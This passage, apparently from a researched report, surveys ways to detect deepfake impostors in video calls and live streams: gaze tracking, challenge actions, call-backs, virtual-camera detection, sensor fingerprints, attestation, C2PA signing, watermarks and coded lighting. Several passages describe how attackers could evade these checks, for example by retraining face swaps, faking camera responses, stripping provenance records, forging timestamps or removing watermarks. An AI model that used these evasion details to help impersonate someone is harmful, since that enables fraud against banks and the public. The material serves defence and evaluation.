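*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) describes a method that tracks the caller's gaze without asking them to do anything or changing anything in the call. It relies on the checker knowing what the caller should be seeing. People tend to look at the other person's face more while listening than while talking, and they use their eyes to signal whose turn it is to speak. A face swap that draws the eyes slightly wrong disturbs this pattern.

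The software estimates where on the screen the caller is looking and measures how far that spot is from six points on the other person's face. It combines these distances with a record of who is speaking. Kohler and colleagues tested it on conversations with 47 volunteers, each lasting at least six and a half minutes, and on two fake versions of every conversation. It needed about a minute of conversation for each decision.

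It was right 82% of the time, but there were two fakes for every genuine recording. If the test data kept that ratio, a program that always answered "fake" would have been right 67% of the time. Accuracy was 99% when the only fakes were from FaceShifter but 73% when they were from DeepFaceLive, so it depends heavily on the quality of the swap.

Estimates of where someone was looking were off by about 4 centimetres on average. Even slight glare on glasses made them very inaccurate, so the researchers controlled the lighting. They also warn that the software could misjudge people with a squint or different social habits, whose gaze may not follow the usual pattern.

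### How an impostor could still pass

Face-swapping tools improve, partly in response to these tests. Mittal and colleagues trained a better version of DeepFaceLab themselves, using plenty of footage of the target and about three weeks of training. They also added a component that separates the face from objects in front of it. The new version handled the actions much better, especially covering the face, so the researchers asked for four actions in a row. By the end of the sequence, viewers' suspicion scores for the improved fakes had risen to nearly 90%, compared with a threshold of 37% in the main experiment. Genuine callers would probably also look more suspicious after four odd requests, but their scores seem very unlikely to get close to 90%.

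Those tools date from 2022, and judging by FaceFusion's results, covering the face may already be a poor test for some newer ones. A company that uses a fixed list of actions will have to keep testing it against current software. It should also mix different actions, so that an attacker has to fix every weakness at once.

A program that generates the whole person can, in principle, follow instructions. InteractiveAvatar, described earlier, already responds to a user's words with actions, and it could pass a test with a generous time limit despite its delay. It is unclear whether it could convincingly show a finger pressing into its cheek, and nobody seems to have tried such systems on these tests.

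Genuine callers may refuse or be unable to do what the checker asks. Mittal and colleagues asked 25 of their participants how willingly they would do each action in an online meeting. People probably mind removing their glasses less than spilling water or poking their cheeks. The actions that disrupted the fakes most were only moderately acceptable. Some people also can't turn their head far or raise a hand to their face, so any service that uses such tests needs to offer them another way to prove who they are.

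Chen and Xu (2026) point out in *RoboFake* that video of a robot with a human-looking face is unedited. If someone covers the robot's mouth or shakes the camera, the hand, shadows and blur are physically correct because software doesn't have to draw them. Chen and Xu therefore expect a robot that can perform the requested action to pass tests designed for face swaps.

Chen and Xu haven't tested that prediction. They tested six passive deepfake detectors on footage of one physical robot, whose face is clearly not human, and on synthetic robot faces. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary real faces, three detectors flagged at least 97% of the main physical-robot frames, a fourth flagged 47%, and the other two flagged fewer than 7%. When the background was hidden, three of the six gave the physical robot's face higher fake scores than a synthetic video of the same robot. This suggests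 that those three were reacting to how strange the face looked, which won't help once robots look more human.

MiniFASNet, a small program built to recognise masks and other false objects, did better. It flagged every frame of the physical robot, but also 14% of similarly processed frames of real people. Two other programs of this type missed the robot completely in one recording.

For now, most people have little reason to worry about the robot attack. A robot head without arms can't cover its nose or hold up a piece of paper, and a criminal can buy face-swapping software far more easily than a lifelike robot. Chen and Xu suggest looking for the faint colour changes that blood flow causes in living skin, which silicone shouldn't show.

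### Asking the host of a public stream

A viewer of a public stream can also test the host by asking in the chat for something unplanned. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) suggests several tasks that involve more than the face, such as folding a shirt, bouncing an object, picking something up or interacting with the background. A recording can't do these on request, and a program that generates the whole scene has to get the hands, cloth and movement right.

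A face swap doesn't alter the hands or the room, so asking the host to fold a shirt won't expose it. A better request also involves the face. The viewer could ask the host to pick up a particular object from the shelf behind them and move it slowly across their face while turning to one side. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* reports a real-time fake that ran at 35 frames a second with hardly any distortion, as long as the face was turned straight to the camera.

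The viewer has to choose the request. Otherwise, the maker of a recording could film the host answering a question from "Anna" and have an accomplice post that question under her name at the right moment. The request should also be specific enough that the host can't have filmed the answer by chance. Asking the host to write a made-up word on a piece of paper is a much better test than "Wave if you're live", since hosts wave all the time.

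A correct response shows that somebody is filming now, but it doesn't show where. The host of a supposed Ukrainian rooftop stream could have been in Ireland and still held up the right word. The viewer would learn more by asking the host to show the word at the window and then, without a cut, turn the camera to a street sign or landmark that the viewer can find on a map. A host in a real war zone may reasonably refuse because the view could give away their position.

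A host's failure to respond is weak evidence of a fake, because a host with thousands of viewers can't answer everyone and the message may scroll past before anyone reads it. It is more suspicious if a host chats for hours but never responds to anything specific, or if the channel has blocked viewers from the chat, as the channel showing the fake Musk stream did.

These tests don't work on an unattended webcam because nobody is there to respond, so a lack of response from a harbour camera doesn't show that the feed is fake. Someone nearby could walk into view and wave, which would test the feed much as the dinghy did, but a distant viewer has to wait for an event that another source can confirm.

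### Call-backs and code words

One of the simplest checks on a caller is a call-back, which doesn't depend on the picture. The person who receives a suspicious request ends the call and rings the supposed caller on a number they already had. The new call goes to the real person's phone, however well the impostor has copied their face. A number from the suspicious call, or from the message that arranged it, isn't safe to use because the impostor could have supplied it. In the Hong Kong case, checking with head office before the transfer instead of after it could have prevented the loss.

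A code word is a secret that two people agree on beforehand, ideally in person. A family might use one for emergency requests for money, and a company might use one for large payments. An impostor using face-swapping software can't get the word from photographs or recordings of the person unless someone says it in a recording. A stranger shouldn't be able to guess the word from social media, and the two people should change it after using it on a call they aren't sure about.

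Both checks fail if the real person is helping the impostor. Mittal and colleagues give the example of a job interview in which the candidate lets someone else appear on camera with the candidate's face. The candidate would answer the call-back and share any code word, so the interviewer would still have to rely on the picture or ask the candidate to come in. Code words also don't help someone watching a stranger's public stream, because the viewer and the host have never agreed on one.

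## Checks on the camera and the software that delivers its picture

A call-back works because it does not depend on the picture. A bank that films applicants through its own app or web page can also rely less on it by checking where the video came from. Software can inspect signs left by the camera, the driver and the browser or app. These signs can reveal an injection attack, in which false video replaces the camera's signal, often through a virtual camera. They are little help when a real camera is pointed at a screen or an actor.

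### How a camera responds to requests

The camera's name is easy to disguise, so Kurmankhojayev and colleagues left it out of the detector they built for virtual cameras. A service can also check what the camera can do. If a device identifies itself as a recent phone but its camera offers only very low resolutions, something is probably wrong. Frame timing can also help, because many webcams lower their frame rate in dim light to collect more light for each frame, which isn't necessary when software plays a file. But a busy computer can also disturb the timing, so unusual timing is only weak evidence of a fake.

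A more active check is to request a change to the camera's settings and observe the result. A longer exposure, for example, should brighten the picture and blur anything that moves. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues tested picture height and frame rate instead. Their web page requested eight heights, from 11 lines to 10,001, and six frame rates, from 1 to 200 frames a second. For each request, it recorded the setting the browser reported, the setting that took effect and how long the change took.

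A physical camera usually takes a moment to reconfigure its hardware. A virtual camera reconfigures in software, which is often faster, and it sometimes reports a change that never happened. The table shows two sessions from the paper, both in Chrome on Linux. The virtual camera came from OBS Studio, a popular streaming program. The paper gives no unit for the times, which are presumably in milliseconds.

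| Height requested | Physical camera | Time | OBS virtual camera | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20 × 11 | 210 | 20 × 11 | 0.8 |
| 22 | 39 × 22 | 1.9 | 39 × 22 | 1.3 |
| 240 | 320 × 240 | 94.5 | 427 × 240 | 1.6 |
| 640 | 1138 × 640 | 91.7 | 640 × 360 | 1.6 |
| 1001 | 1780 × 1001 | 92.2 | 640 × 360 | 1.2 |
| 3001 | 1920 × 1080 | 1.7 | 640 × 360 | 1.3 |

The physical camera fulfilled two of the requests almost instantly. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues suggest that standard sizes are quicker to set, but 22 lines is not a standard size. More likely, the camera was already in a suitable mode and the browser only had to rescale the picture. A single fast response is therefore weak evidence, and the detector has to use the whole pattern of response times.

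### Results from 32,812 sessions

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at the company Verigram in Kazakhstan collected these measurements from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. They trained two models that each combine many small decision trees, and a third that merges the two. All three had an AUC above 0.9.

After the sessions ended, the researchers used the recorded video and other session data to decide which were attacks. They don't say who carried out the attacks, which could have come from criminals, hired testers or both. Any attack they missed would have been counted as a genuine session. They also had no separate group for honest people using a virtual camera, so the results don't show how often the detector would reject them.

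The next table gives the detector's error rates at three thresholds. The last column is a calculation for a service where one session in a thousand is an attack.

| Attacks missed (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | Genuine users rejected for each attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 162 |
| 1% | 68.3% | 689 |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 917 |

Only the first setting looks usable, and even with that setting about one honest customer in seven would fail. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues say the false-positive rate is low enough for screening without much inconvenience. That is reasonable if customers who fail only face another check, but not if failing ends their application. They recommend combining a lenient threshold with other defences, which could catch some of the attacks that get through.

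Performance at the two stricter settings is also hard to measure. The researchers tested on a fifth of the sessions, which would include about 562 attacks. One percent of those is five or six attacks, and 0.1% is less than one, so the last row depends on the one or two attacks that looked most like a physical camera.

The mix of devices may have made the task easier. Linux accounted for 225 attacks but only nine genuine sessions, and Firefox for 512 attacks and 408 genuine sessions, even though genuine sessions outnumbered attacks by more than ten to one overall. Browsers and operating systems affect how a camera responds, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise Linux or Firefox. However, the researchers report that training on a larger collection noticeably improved the results.

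An attacker who controls the device could falsify the responses. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues expected this to take more expertise and effort than it was worth. It may become worthwhile if more banks adopt the check, because many attackers could then use one person's work.

### Compression before the video arrives

Husseini and Dugelay treat traces of compression as a sign of injected video. They trained their detector on frames from five public collections of uncompressed video and on compressed copies in four common formats. On a sixth collection, the detector's AUC was between 0.979 and 0.993 for those four formats and 0.965 for MPEG-4, which was not in the training data.

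Husseini and Dugelay don't give a false-positive rate, but their other figures imply one of about 15%, assuming equal numbers of compressed and uncompressed frames. On the most lightly compressed video, the detector flagged about 14% of the compressed frames, so a flag there didn't help tell compressed frames from uncompressed ones.

The test videos came from collections for measuring video quality, not from identity checks. Real webcams may also cause more false alarms. At two bytes per pixel, a full high-definition picture at 30 frames a second needs

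1920 × 1080 × 2 × 30 ≈ 124 million bytes a second

USB 2.0, the connection on many webcams, can carry at most 60 million bytes per second. A webcam that sends full high-definition video over it therefore has to compress the picture before sending it, and this detector could mistake the compressed video for injected video. The method seems better suited to a phone app with access to raw frames.

### The noise of one sensor

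No two image sensors are exactly alike. Some pixels respond slightly more strongly to light than their neighbours, and the pattern stays much the same for years. A simple model of one pixel is

recorded brightness = true brightness × (1 + K) + random noise

where K is a small number that belongs to that pixel. Software can estimate K by smoothing each frame, subtracting the smoothed version from the original and averaging what is left over many frames. The random noise largely cancels out, leaving a map of K that serves as the camera's fingerprint.

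The software checks a new video by comparing the video's leftover noise with the stored map. Even a weak match can be convincing. With a million independent pixels, unrelated patterns typically have a correlation of about 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001, positive or negative. A correlation of 0.02 would be very strong evidence that the video and the map came from the same sensor.

Compression weakens the fingerprint, and image stabilisation shifts it, so the pixels no longer line up. With a fixed webcam, the edges of the quay and the headland are also in the same place in every frame, so averaging keeps them along with the fingerprint. Filming a plain surface or many different scenes gives a better reference map.

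A bank can use a sensor fingerprint only if it already has video from the customer's camera, so it cannot check first-time applicants this way. If a returning customer's video comes from a different sensor, the bank would have reason to make another check, but not proof of fraud, because the customer may have bought a new phone.

Sensor noise also can't be used to tell when a video was filmed. An old recording from the right camera still has that camera's fingerprint, so looped footage would pass the check. The fingerprint is more useful for linking videos. If two channels claim to show harbours in different countries but their pictures match the same sensor, at least one claim is probably false.

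### Proof that the app and phone are unmodified

A phone can provide stronger evidence about its software than a browser on a laptop can. Device and app attestation uses a secret key that the phone's maker protects in hardware, and usually works like this:

1. The bank's server sends the app a new random number.
2. The phone, or a server run by the phone's maker or the maker of its operating system, signs a statement containing that number. The statement identifies the app and may also describe the condition of the phone's software.
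3. The bank checks the signature with a public key. A valid signature shows that the statement came from the expected source and that nobody has changed it.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old statement. Google and Apple offer such services to app developers. Carta lists other in-app defences, such as making the app's code hard to read and checking for tampering while it runs.

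Attestation makes it much harder to put a false camera between the sensor and the app, but it doesn't prove that the picture is genuine, because an unmodified app on an unmodified phone can still film a screen. The bank also has to trust that nobody has found a way around the phone's protections. Some honest customers will fail the check, including people who have old phones or have installed a different operating system.

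Extending the proof to the camera would close part of the gap. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider such proof technically possible but unlikely to become compulsory soon, and many webcams have no protection. Husseini and Dugelay describe signing inside the hardware as the ideal solution, but it would require camera makers, operating-system developers and identity-check companies to cooperate, which they had not managed to do.

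### Tests of commercial checks

Independent researchers have found large differences between the advertised and actual performance of identity checks. In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the online services of six major suppliers to the Chinese market, which they identify by code names. Other companies build these services into their own apps, which inherit any weaknesses.

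The table shows results for four suppliers' checks of a single still image. The fakes came from face-swapping software, and the percentages count only images that passed every stage, including the comparison with the real person's face.

| Supplier | Genuine images accepted | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| BD | 68% | 78% |
| TC | 42% | 56% |
| CW | 97% | Over 95% |
| iFT | 99% | Over 95% |

BD and TC accepted a larger share of fakes than of genuine images, partly because many of the genuine images, which came from social media, had poor lighting or an awkward pose. Customers following instructions in a bank's app would probably pass more often. But a check that accepts over 95% of fakes provides hardly any protection, however many genuine users it accepts.

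Video checks did somewhat better. When the person only had to face the camera, at least one deepfake program got more than 40% of its videos past every supplier that offered this check. Asking the person to speak random digits or move their head added little security. The head movements often visibly damaged the false face, as in the experiments described in the last section, but TC's deepfake detector still accepted every video from one program.

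Only BD and TC had deepfake detectors. BD's detector accepted one program's fake videos more often than genuine ones, at about 60% versus 37%.

The suppliers also accepted genuine videos of some groups more often than others. TC accepted 63% of genuine videos of white people and 42% of those of people of colour, and 78% of those of women and 41% of those of men. Each group had 100 videos from a research collection.

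Penn State's *Deepfakes expose vulnerabilities in certain facial recognition technology* reports that the researchers told the suppliers what they had found, and that one supplier announced a deepfake-detection project. Later work examined the software kits that companies build into mobile apps. In *The Living Dead Hacking Mobile Face Recognition SDK*, Wang (2023) mentions a 2019 case in which two men opened 76 false accounts at a bank.

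Since then, the US Department of Homeland Security has run larger tests on ordinary smartphones, using presentation attacks such as masks and screens. It tested six systems that ask the user to do something and 12 that don't. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports wide differences between products. The best accepted none of the attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Paravision (2026), which sells one of the 12 systems that ask nothing of the user, announced that its product was the only one of the 12 to meet all the department's targets.

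A product that performs well against masks may still fail against injected video. In September, Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that DHS is extending its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents.

### The European specification

In November 2024, the European standards committee CEN published the first formal specification for testing defences against injection, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099). It covers false data that enters a system after capture and before the software analyses the face. A laboratory tries to get such data through and also checks that the system accepts genuine users.

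The laboratory first looks for an attack that succeeds, then tries to repeat it. It rates each successful attack by the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge it took, and by a few other factors. An attack that needs only common software therefore counts more heavily against a product than one that takes a specialist weeks. The three levels of testing, called basic, substantial and high, differ in the number of attacks and days of work.

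Test levels are safer to compare by name than by number, because the numbering varies. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that iProov, which sells face checks, passed at "Level 2 (High)". But in a sponsored Biometric Update article, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), the testing company iBeta calls level 2 "substantial" and level 3 "high".

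Several products have done well in testing. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that the identity company Idemia's product stopped every attack in its test. Persona (2026) announced in November that its Android software had passed at the high level. That certificate doesn't cover any web page or iPhone app from Persona. Companies have little reason to publicise a failure, so these announcements don't show how many products fail.

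An attack may still succeed against a system with a perfect score. If a laboratory makes 300 independent attempts with typical attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Next year's attacks may also work differently. Carta, who edited the specification, tells laboratories and suppliers that no system is invulnerable.

The specification also does not cover presentation attacks or the quality of cryptographic parts such as secure chips. A bank that relies on attestation therefore needs separate evidence that the phone protects its keys.

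CEN approved the document for an initial three years, with a review after two to consider making it a full European standard. That review is due about now. ISO is still developing a worldwide standard based on the European one. Comments on the first working draft of ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, closed in June 2025. The laboratory iBeta expects publication in 2027. Another laboratory, Ingenium, said in February 2026 that a mature standard would take almost two more years, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*. ISO's separate standard for testing deepfake detectors is at an earlier stage.

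European law has made injection testing more important. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (2026) sets rules for some people who sign up remotely for the EU's digital identity wallets, which hold official credentials on a phone. It requires an identity-checking standard that refers to CEN/TS 18099, though the regulation doesn't name CEN/TS 18099 itself. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* explains that providers need certification at the high level to issue credentials to the wallets.

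The deadline for trust-service providers, the companies approved to issue secure electronic signatures, is less clear. That article gives 21 May 2026, whereas Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, gives the end of the year.

### Who counts the attacks

Companies often justify these checks by citing steep growth in attacks. Carta repeats iProov's claim that injection attacks rose by 783% in 2024, and the research firm Gartner's figure of 200% for 2023. A 783% rise could be from 100 attacks to 883, or from 100,000 to 883,000. The rise could also partly reflect more customers or better detection, since a company can count only the attacks it notices.

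iProov sells protection against these attacks, and Carta directs a laboratory that sells tests of such protection. Biometric Update forecasts more than four billion injection attacks by 2028, in a market report that it publishes with the consultancy Goode Intelligence. None of this makes the figures false, and the people who deal with attacks are well placed to notice an increase. But the figures count attempts seen or predicted by businesses with something to sell, and they don't show how many attempts succeeded.

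### What can work outside a bank

A bank can ask a customer to turn off a virtual camera and try again. This is harder to ask on an ordinary video call, where people use virtual cameras to blur the room behind them, show slides beside their face or turn a phone into a webcam. In those cases the software passes on a genuine live picture. An employer could reasonably ask for a direct camera feed in a job interview or before a large payment, but blocking every virtual camera would mostly inconvenience honest people.

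A viewer of a public stream can't request a new camera setting or a signed statement from the host's phone. The viewer receives only the platform's compressed copy. Some sensor noise may survive in it, but the viewer would need reference footage from the same camera to use it, and even then would be unlikely to get a usable result.

If a host streams from the platform's own phone app, the platform could use attestation and test how the camera responds. If the stream comes from outside software, the platform sees the compressed video, the connection and whatever the software reports about itself. Streaming through a program such as OBS is normal, so its presence is no reason for suspicion.

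For the harbour webcam, the owner may control the camera, the computer and the streaming program. The platform could still notice that the same account sends several supposed live views from one computer, or that a stream restarts at exactly the same point each day. Either would justify a closer look, although one company may legitimately run many webcams and restart them on a timer.

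## Signed video, watermarks and platform labels

The people who make or film a video can add a mark for others to check later. A camera or broadcaster can sign the video cryptographically, and an event organiser can put a faint code in the lamps, which every camera in the room then records. Both methods help to show that a video is genuine. An AI company can hide a watermark in everything its generator produces, which helps to show that a video is synthetic.

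### Signing a finished video

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes the main standard for signed media. It calls its provenance records Content Credentials. A record states which device or program made a file and what happened to it afterwards. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how software gathers these statements into a "claim" and signs it. For a video, the steps are roughly these:

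1. The camera calculates a hash of the video. Unlike the rough hash for finding loops, this one changes completely if a single bit of the video changes.
2. It puts the hash in a list with other statements, such as the camera model and the time.
3. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the camera.
4. It attaches the list, the signature and a certificate that says whose key it is.

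A viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the list. It then checks the signature with the matching public key, which anyone can obtain. The hashes differ if someone has altered the picture, and the signature check fails if they have also altered the hash in the list.

A faker can still sign a false video with their own key. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) therefore distinguishes two results. "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the record or the video, but the signer could be anyone. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's approved list.

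Re-encoding a video changes its hash, even if the picture looks the same, so the original signature no longer matches after a platform recompresses an upload. To preserve the video's history, the platform has to check the original record, make its own version and sign a new record that lists the change.

### Signing a live stream

Signing a long video with one hash would force viewers to download all of it before checking any part. For finished files, C2PA avoids this with a Merkle tree. Software divides the video into pieces, hashes each one, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left, and signs that final hash. With eight pieces, a player can check any one of them using three other hashes.

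Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for live video because nobody can build the tree until the last piece exists, and a broadcaster can't know what someone will say next in an interview. *AMP* (2020), an earlier design for signed media, lists further problems with streams: services change the resolution to suit the connection, some data gets lost on the way, and viewers skip back and forth.

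C2PA added support for live video in version 2.3 of its specification, from January 2026, and the current version, 2.4, keeps it. The sender signs each segment of video separately, and a segment usually lasts one to ten seconds. The specification defines two ways to sign segments (C2PA, 2026).

In the first method, every segment carries a full provenance record that includes the identifier of the previous segment's record, so the segments form a chain (SVTA's *Manifest Box Validation*). If someone cuts a segment out, the next one points to a record the player never received.

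The second method needs much less data. The stream starts with one full record, which also contains the public halves of short-lived "session keys". After that, each segment carries only a small message with its signature and its position in the stream. SVTA's *VSI/EMSG Validation*, part of the documentation for an open-source library, describes how a player checks every signature against those keys. If someone replaces the video in segment 41, its hash no longer matches. If they delete the segment, the count jumps from 40 to 42, and if they put segment 12 in its place, the count goes backwards.

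Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports a working demonstration in which the second method added 0.56% to the data sent. Earlier work that put a full record in every segment added about 5% on low-quality streams. For a two-second segment at one megabit a second, those percentages equal about 1,400 and 12,500 bytes.

Video calls need a different approach because they usually send a continuous stream of compressed frames instead of segments. IBC's *Open Source C2PA live-streaming ingestion with WebRTC using Digitally Signed Content* proposes putting the signatures inside the compressed video. A demonstration was planned for WebRTC, the technology behind most calls in a web browser.

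Broadcasters have begun to try these methods. According to a presentation by Quinn (2025), the BBC's research department tested a pre-release version of Sony's PXW-Z300, a news camera that signs its footage. The German broadcaster WDR supplied programmes tagged with its name and station for a streaming trial with Unified Streaming and the software company Qualabs. These trials show that the equipment works, but not whether viewers notice a signature or would notice that a fake lacks one.

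A fake Nvidia keynote outranked the real one in YouTube's search results. If Nvidia had signed its stream, the fake could not have carried the company's signature, but viewers would have had no reason to find a missing signature strange, because nearly every stream today is unsigned.

A signed stream can also be a replay. Someone can record yesterday's signed stream and send it again with every signature intact. To detect this, a player has to compare the signed time with the current time. A broadcaster's software can also divide an old file into segments and sign each one as it goes out, which a player can detect only if the camera added its own signature during filming.

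### Forged times and withdrawn keys

The date and time are among the weaker parts of a C2PA record. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyses versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and reports tests of products that use it. An outside service can supply a signed timestamp for a record, but the signed record contains no reference to that timestamp. The researchers replaced the timestamp on a picture, and checking tools displayed the new date without a warning.

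They also describe how the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have invalidated its signatures. Months later, one approved checking tool still reported the image's signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, because C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect users' privacy.

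The location recorded in a signed file can also be unreliable. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores GPS coordinates in a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover, so that people can remove them later. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the coordinates on a signed photograph, and an approved tool displayed the false location. Someone checking whether a clip came from Cornwall would look at this same field.

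C2PA says the products it approves meet published security requirements and have been shown to work correctly. By 14 May 2026 it had approved 54 products from 31 companies. Golaszewski and colleagues say approval rests largely on companies' own reports, with no inspection of source code, and advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. Two approved tools have given contradictory verdicts, which supports their criticism of the approval process. However, the researchers' published examples are still images, so the new live method may have different weaknesses. The underlying cryptography is sound, and better checking could fix most of these faults.

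### Hidden watermarks

A provenance record is easy to remove because it is stored alongside the picture, while a watermark is part of the picture itself. A simple watermark can be too faint to see and still be easy to detect.

A watermark can be a secret pattern that randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel in a million-pixel frame. The generator makes each +1 pixel one brightness level lighter and each −1 pixel one level darker. The detector subtracts the frame's average brightness, multiplies each pixel by its pattern value and averages the results. In an unmarked frame whose brightness varies by about 30 levels, this average is typically within 30/√1,000,000 = 0.03 of zero. In the marked frame it is about 1, more than thirty times the usual variation. Even if compression destroyed nine-tenths of the mark, the average would be about 0.1, still over three times the usual variation.

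Google's SynthID watermarks images and video with neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. Developers of such systems usually train one network to add the mark and another to find it after compression, cropping and other changes. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. At that time, only selected testers could use the checking service.

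Finding the watermark is good evidence that a particular company's generator made at least part of the picture, but it doesn't by itself prove deceit. C2PA warns that people can sometimes remove or forge watermarks, so someone could have added one to embarrassing footage to discredit it.

The absence of a watermark is only weak evidence that a stream is real. The faker may have used a generator that doesn't add one, or open-source software with the watermarking step removed. Suppose 10% of streams are synthetic, half of those come from generators that add a watermark, and the detector finds 90% of the watermarks. It would flag 45% of the synthetic streams, and a stream it didn't flag would still have a 5.8% chance of being synthetic. The test also can't catch looped footage, video games or acted scenes, which have no AI watermark to detect.

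Most people can't check a video for an invisible watermark. OpenAI put one in videos from its Sora app but kept the detector for internal use, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). In August 2026 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, looked for detectors from 13 companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

C2PA recommends combining provenance records with watermarks or fingerprints. If a video loses its record, software can use the watermark to find the record in a database. It can also use a fingerprint, a summary of the picture that needs to match only approximately. The combination should survive reposting better than the record alone, but it helps only with videos that once had a record.

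Checking a file's signed record against its watermark could reveal contradictions. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that an attacker can strip the record from a file and attach a new one with different information. If the new record lists a camera as the source but the picture contains a generator's watermark, something is wrong, even though the signature is valid.

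### Coded light

Cameras and AI generators mark video only if their makers cooperate. *Noise-Coded Illumination* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to put the mark in the room's lighting instead, so that it appears in video from any camera, including a stranger's phone.

A controller makes a lamp brighten and dim very slightly in a secret random pattern. Each pixel then follows

brightness = (steady light + code) × reflectance + noise

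where reflectance is how much of the lamp's light that spot sends to the camera. Anyone with the code can recover the reflectance by multiplying each frame's brightness by the code, adding up the results and dividing by the sum of the squared code values.

Suppose a lamp has a steady brightness of 100 and a code of +2, −1, −2, +1 over four frames. A wall that reflects half of the light has brightnesses of 51, 49.5, 49 and 50.5. The calculation gives

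(2 × 51 − 49.5 − 2 × 49 + 50.5) / 10 = 5 / 10 = 0.5

which is the right reflectance. If someone pastes in an object with a steady brightness of 50, the same sum is 100 − 50 − 100 + 50 = 0. Doing this for every pixel produces a "code image", which shows the scene as if only the coded lamp were lighting it. The wall looks normal in it and the pasted object is black.

The code also shows when each moment was filmed, because every stretch of the pattern is different. In a staged interview, the researchers spliced in answers that the guest had given during an earlier sound check. The code showed that those answers were filmed before the questions.

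Michael and colleagues tried the method in nine real scenes, including a lecture hall, a conference room and a public event. None of the more than 100 people at the event noticed the flicker. One version used an LED lamp that cost less than $50, with a few changes to its circuits, and another used ordinary computer and television screens. The code varies between 2 and 9 times a second, slow enough for a camera recording 24 frames a second to capture but too fast to affect most cameras' automatic exposure. It survived compression by popular video sites, a big advantage over many passive detectors, which lose the fine traces they rely on after a few re-encodings.

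Outdoors, random variation in the daylight swamped the code, and the researchers' first attempt to match the video failed. They succeeded only by concentrating on shaded parts of the picture. Constant movement also causes trouble, as does extreme compression, although the timing stays readable for longer than the code image. Dark objects can look pasted in because they reflect so little light. An editor who changes only the colour of something, such as a jacket, may leave no trace.

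The published results are demonstrations, mostly judged by eye, so they don't give a detection rate or a false-positive rate. Michael and colleagues tested several attacks by someone who knew about the coded lamps but not the code. The attacks generally left visible errors, though new ones might not.

The timing is especially useful for live video, because an organiser who knows the code could compare the latest few seconds of a stream with the lamps' current pattern and catch a replay from the day before. A real-time generator would have to copy the flicker correctly onto every surface in the room. But ordinary viewers can't do the check without the code, and publishing it would help fakers too. Michael and colleagues don't settle who should hold the code. The method also can't help where nobody controls the lights, such as on a rooftop in a war zone.

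### Do platforms show the marks?

A mark is useful to the public only if platforms keep it and tell people about it. In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see that disclosure.

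Indicator ran two larger tests on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label synthetic content.

| Test | Material posted | Share labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about 33%, Instagram 14% |

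In the October test, Indicator found that Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. By March, every platform except Instagram had improved, but Indicator reported that whether content was labeled still depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used to upload the file.

The March failures were partly due to incompatible formats. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, explains that Meta's generator used an ordinary data field for photographs, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA records. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary field, and LinkedIn only C2PA. LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta, so it scored about two-thirds. Pinterest read both formats but missed Google's more complicated version of C2PA. Engineers could fix these faults fairly easily, so the scores reflect the companies'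 priorities more than the limits of the technology.

Platforms probably label real deceptive posts less often than these test posts. Both organisations used well-known generators and reported no attempt to hide the marks, whereas a scammer has good reason to choose an unmarked generator or strip the record. A 2025 study by AI Forensics, which investigates online platforms, looked at AI images that other people had posted. About half of those in TikTok's search results had a label. On Instagram 23% did, but that was only about three of 13 posts.

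None of these tests used a live stream. Live streams are harder to label because streaming software can send a generator's output straight to the platform without saving a file that could hold a record.

### Platform rules

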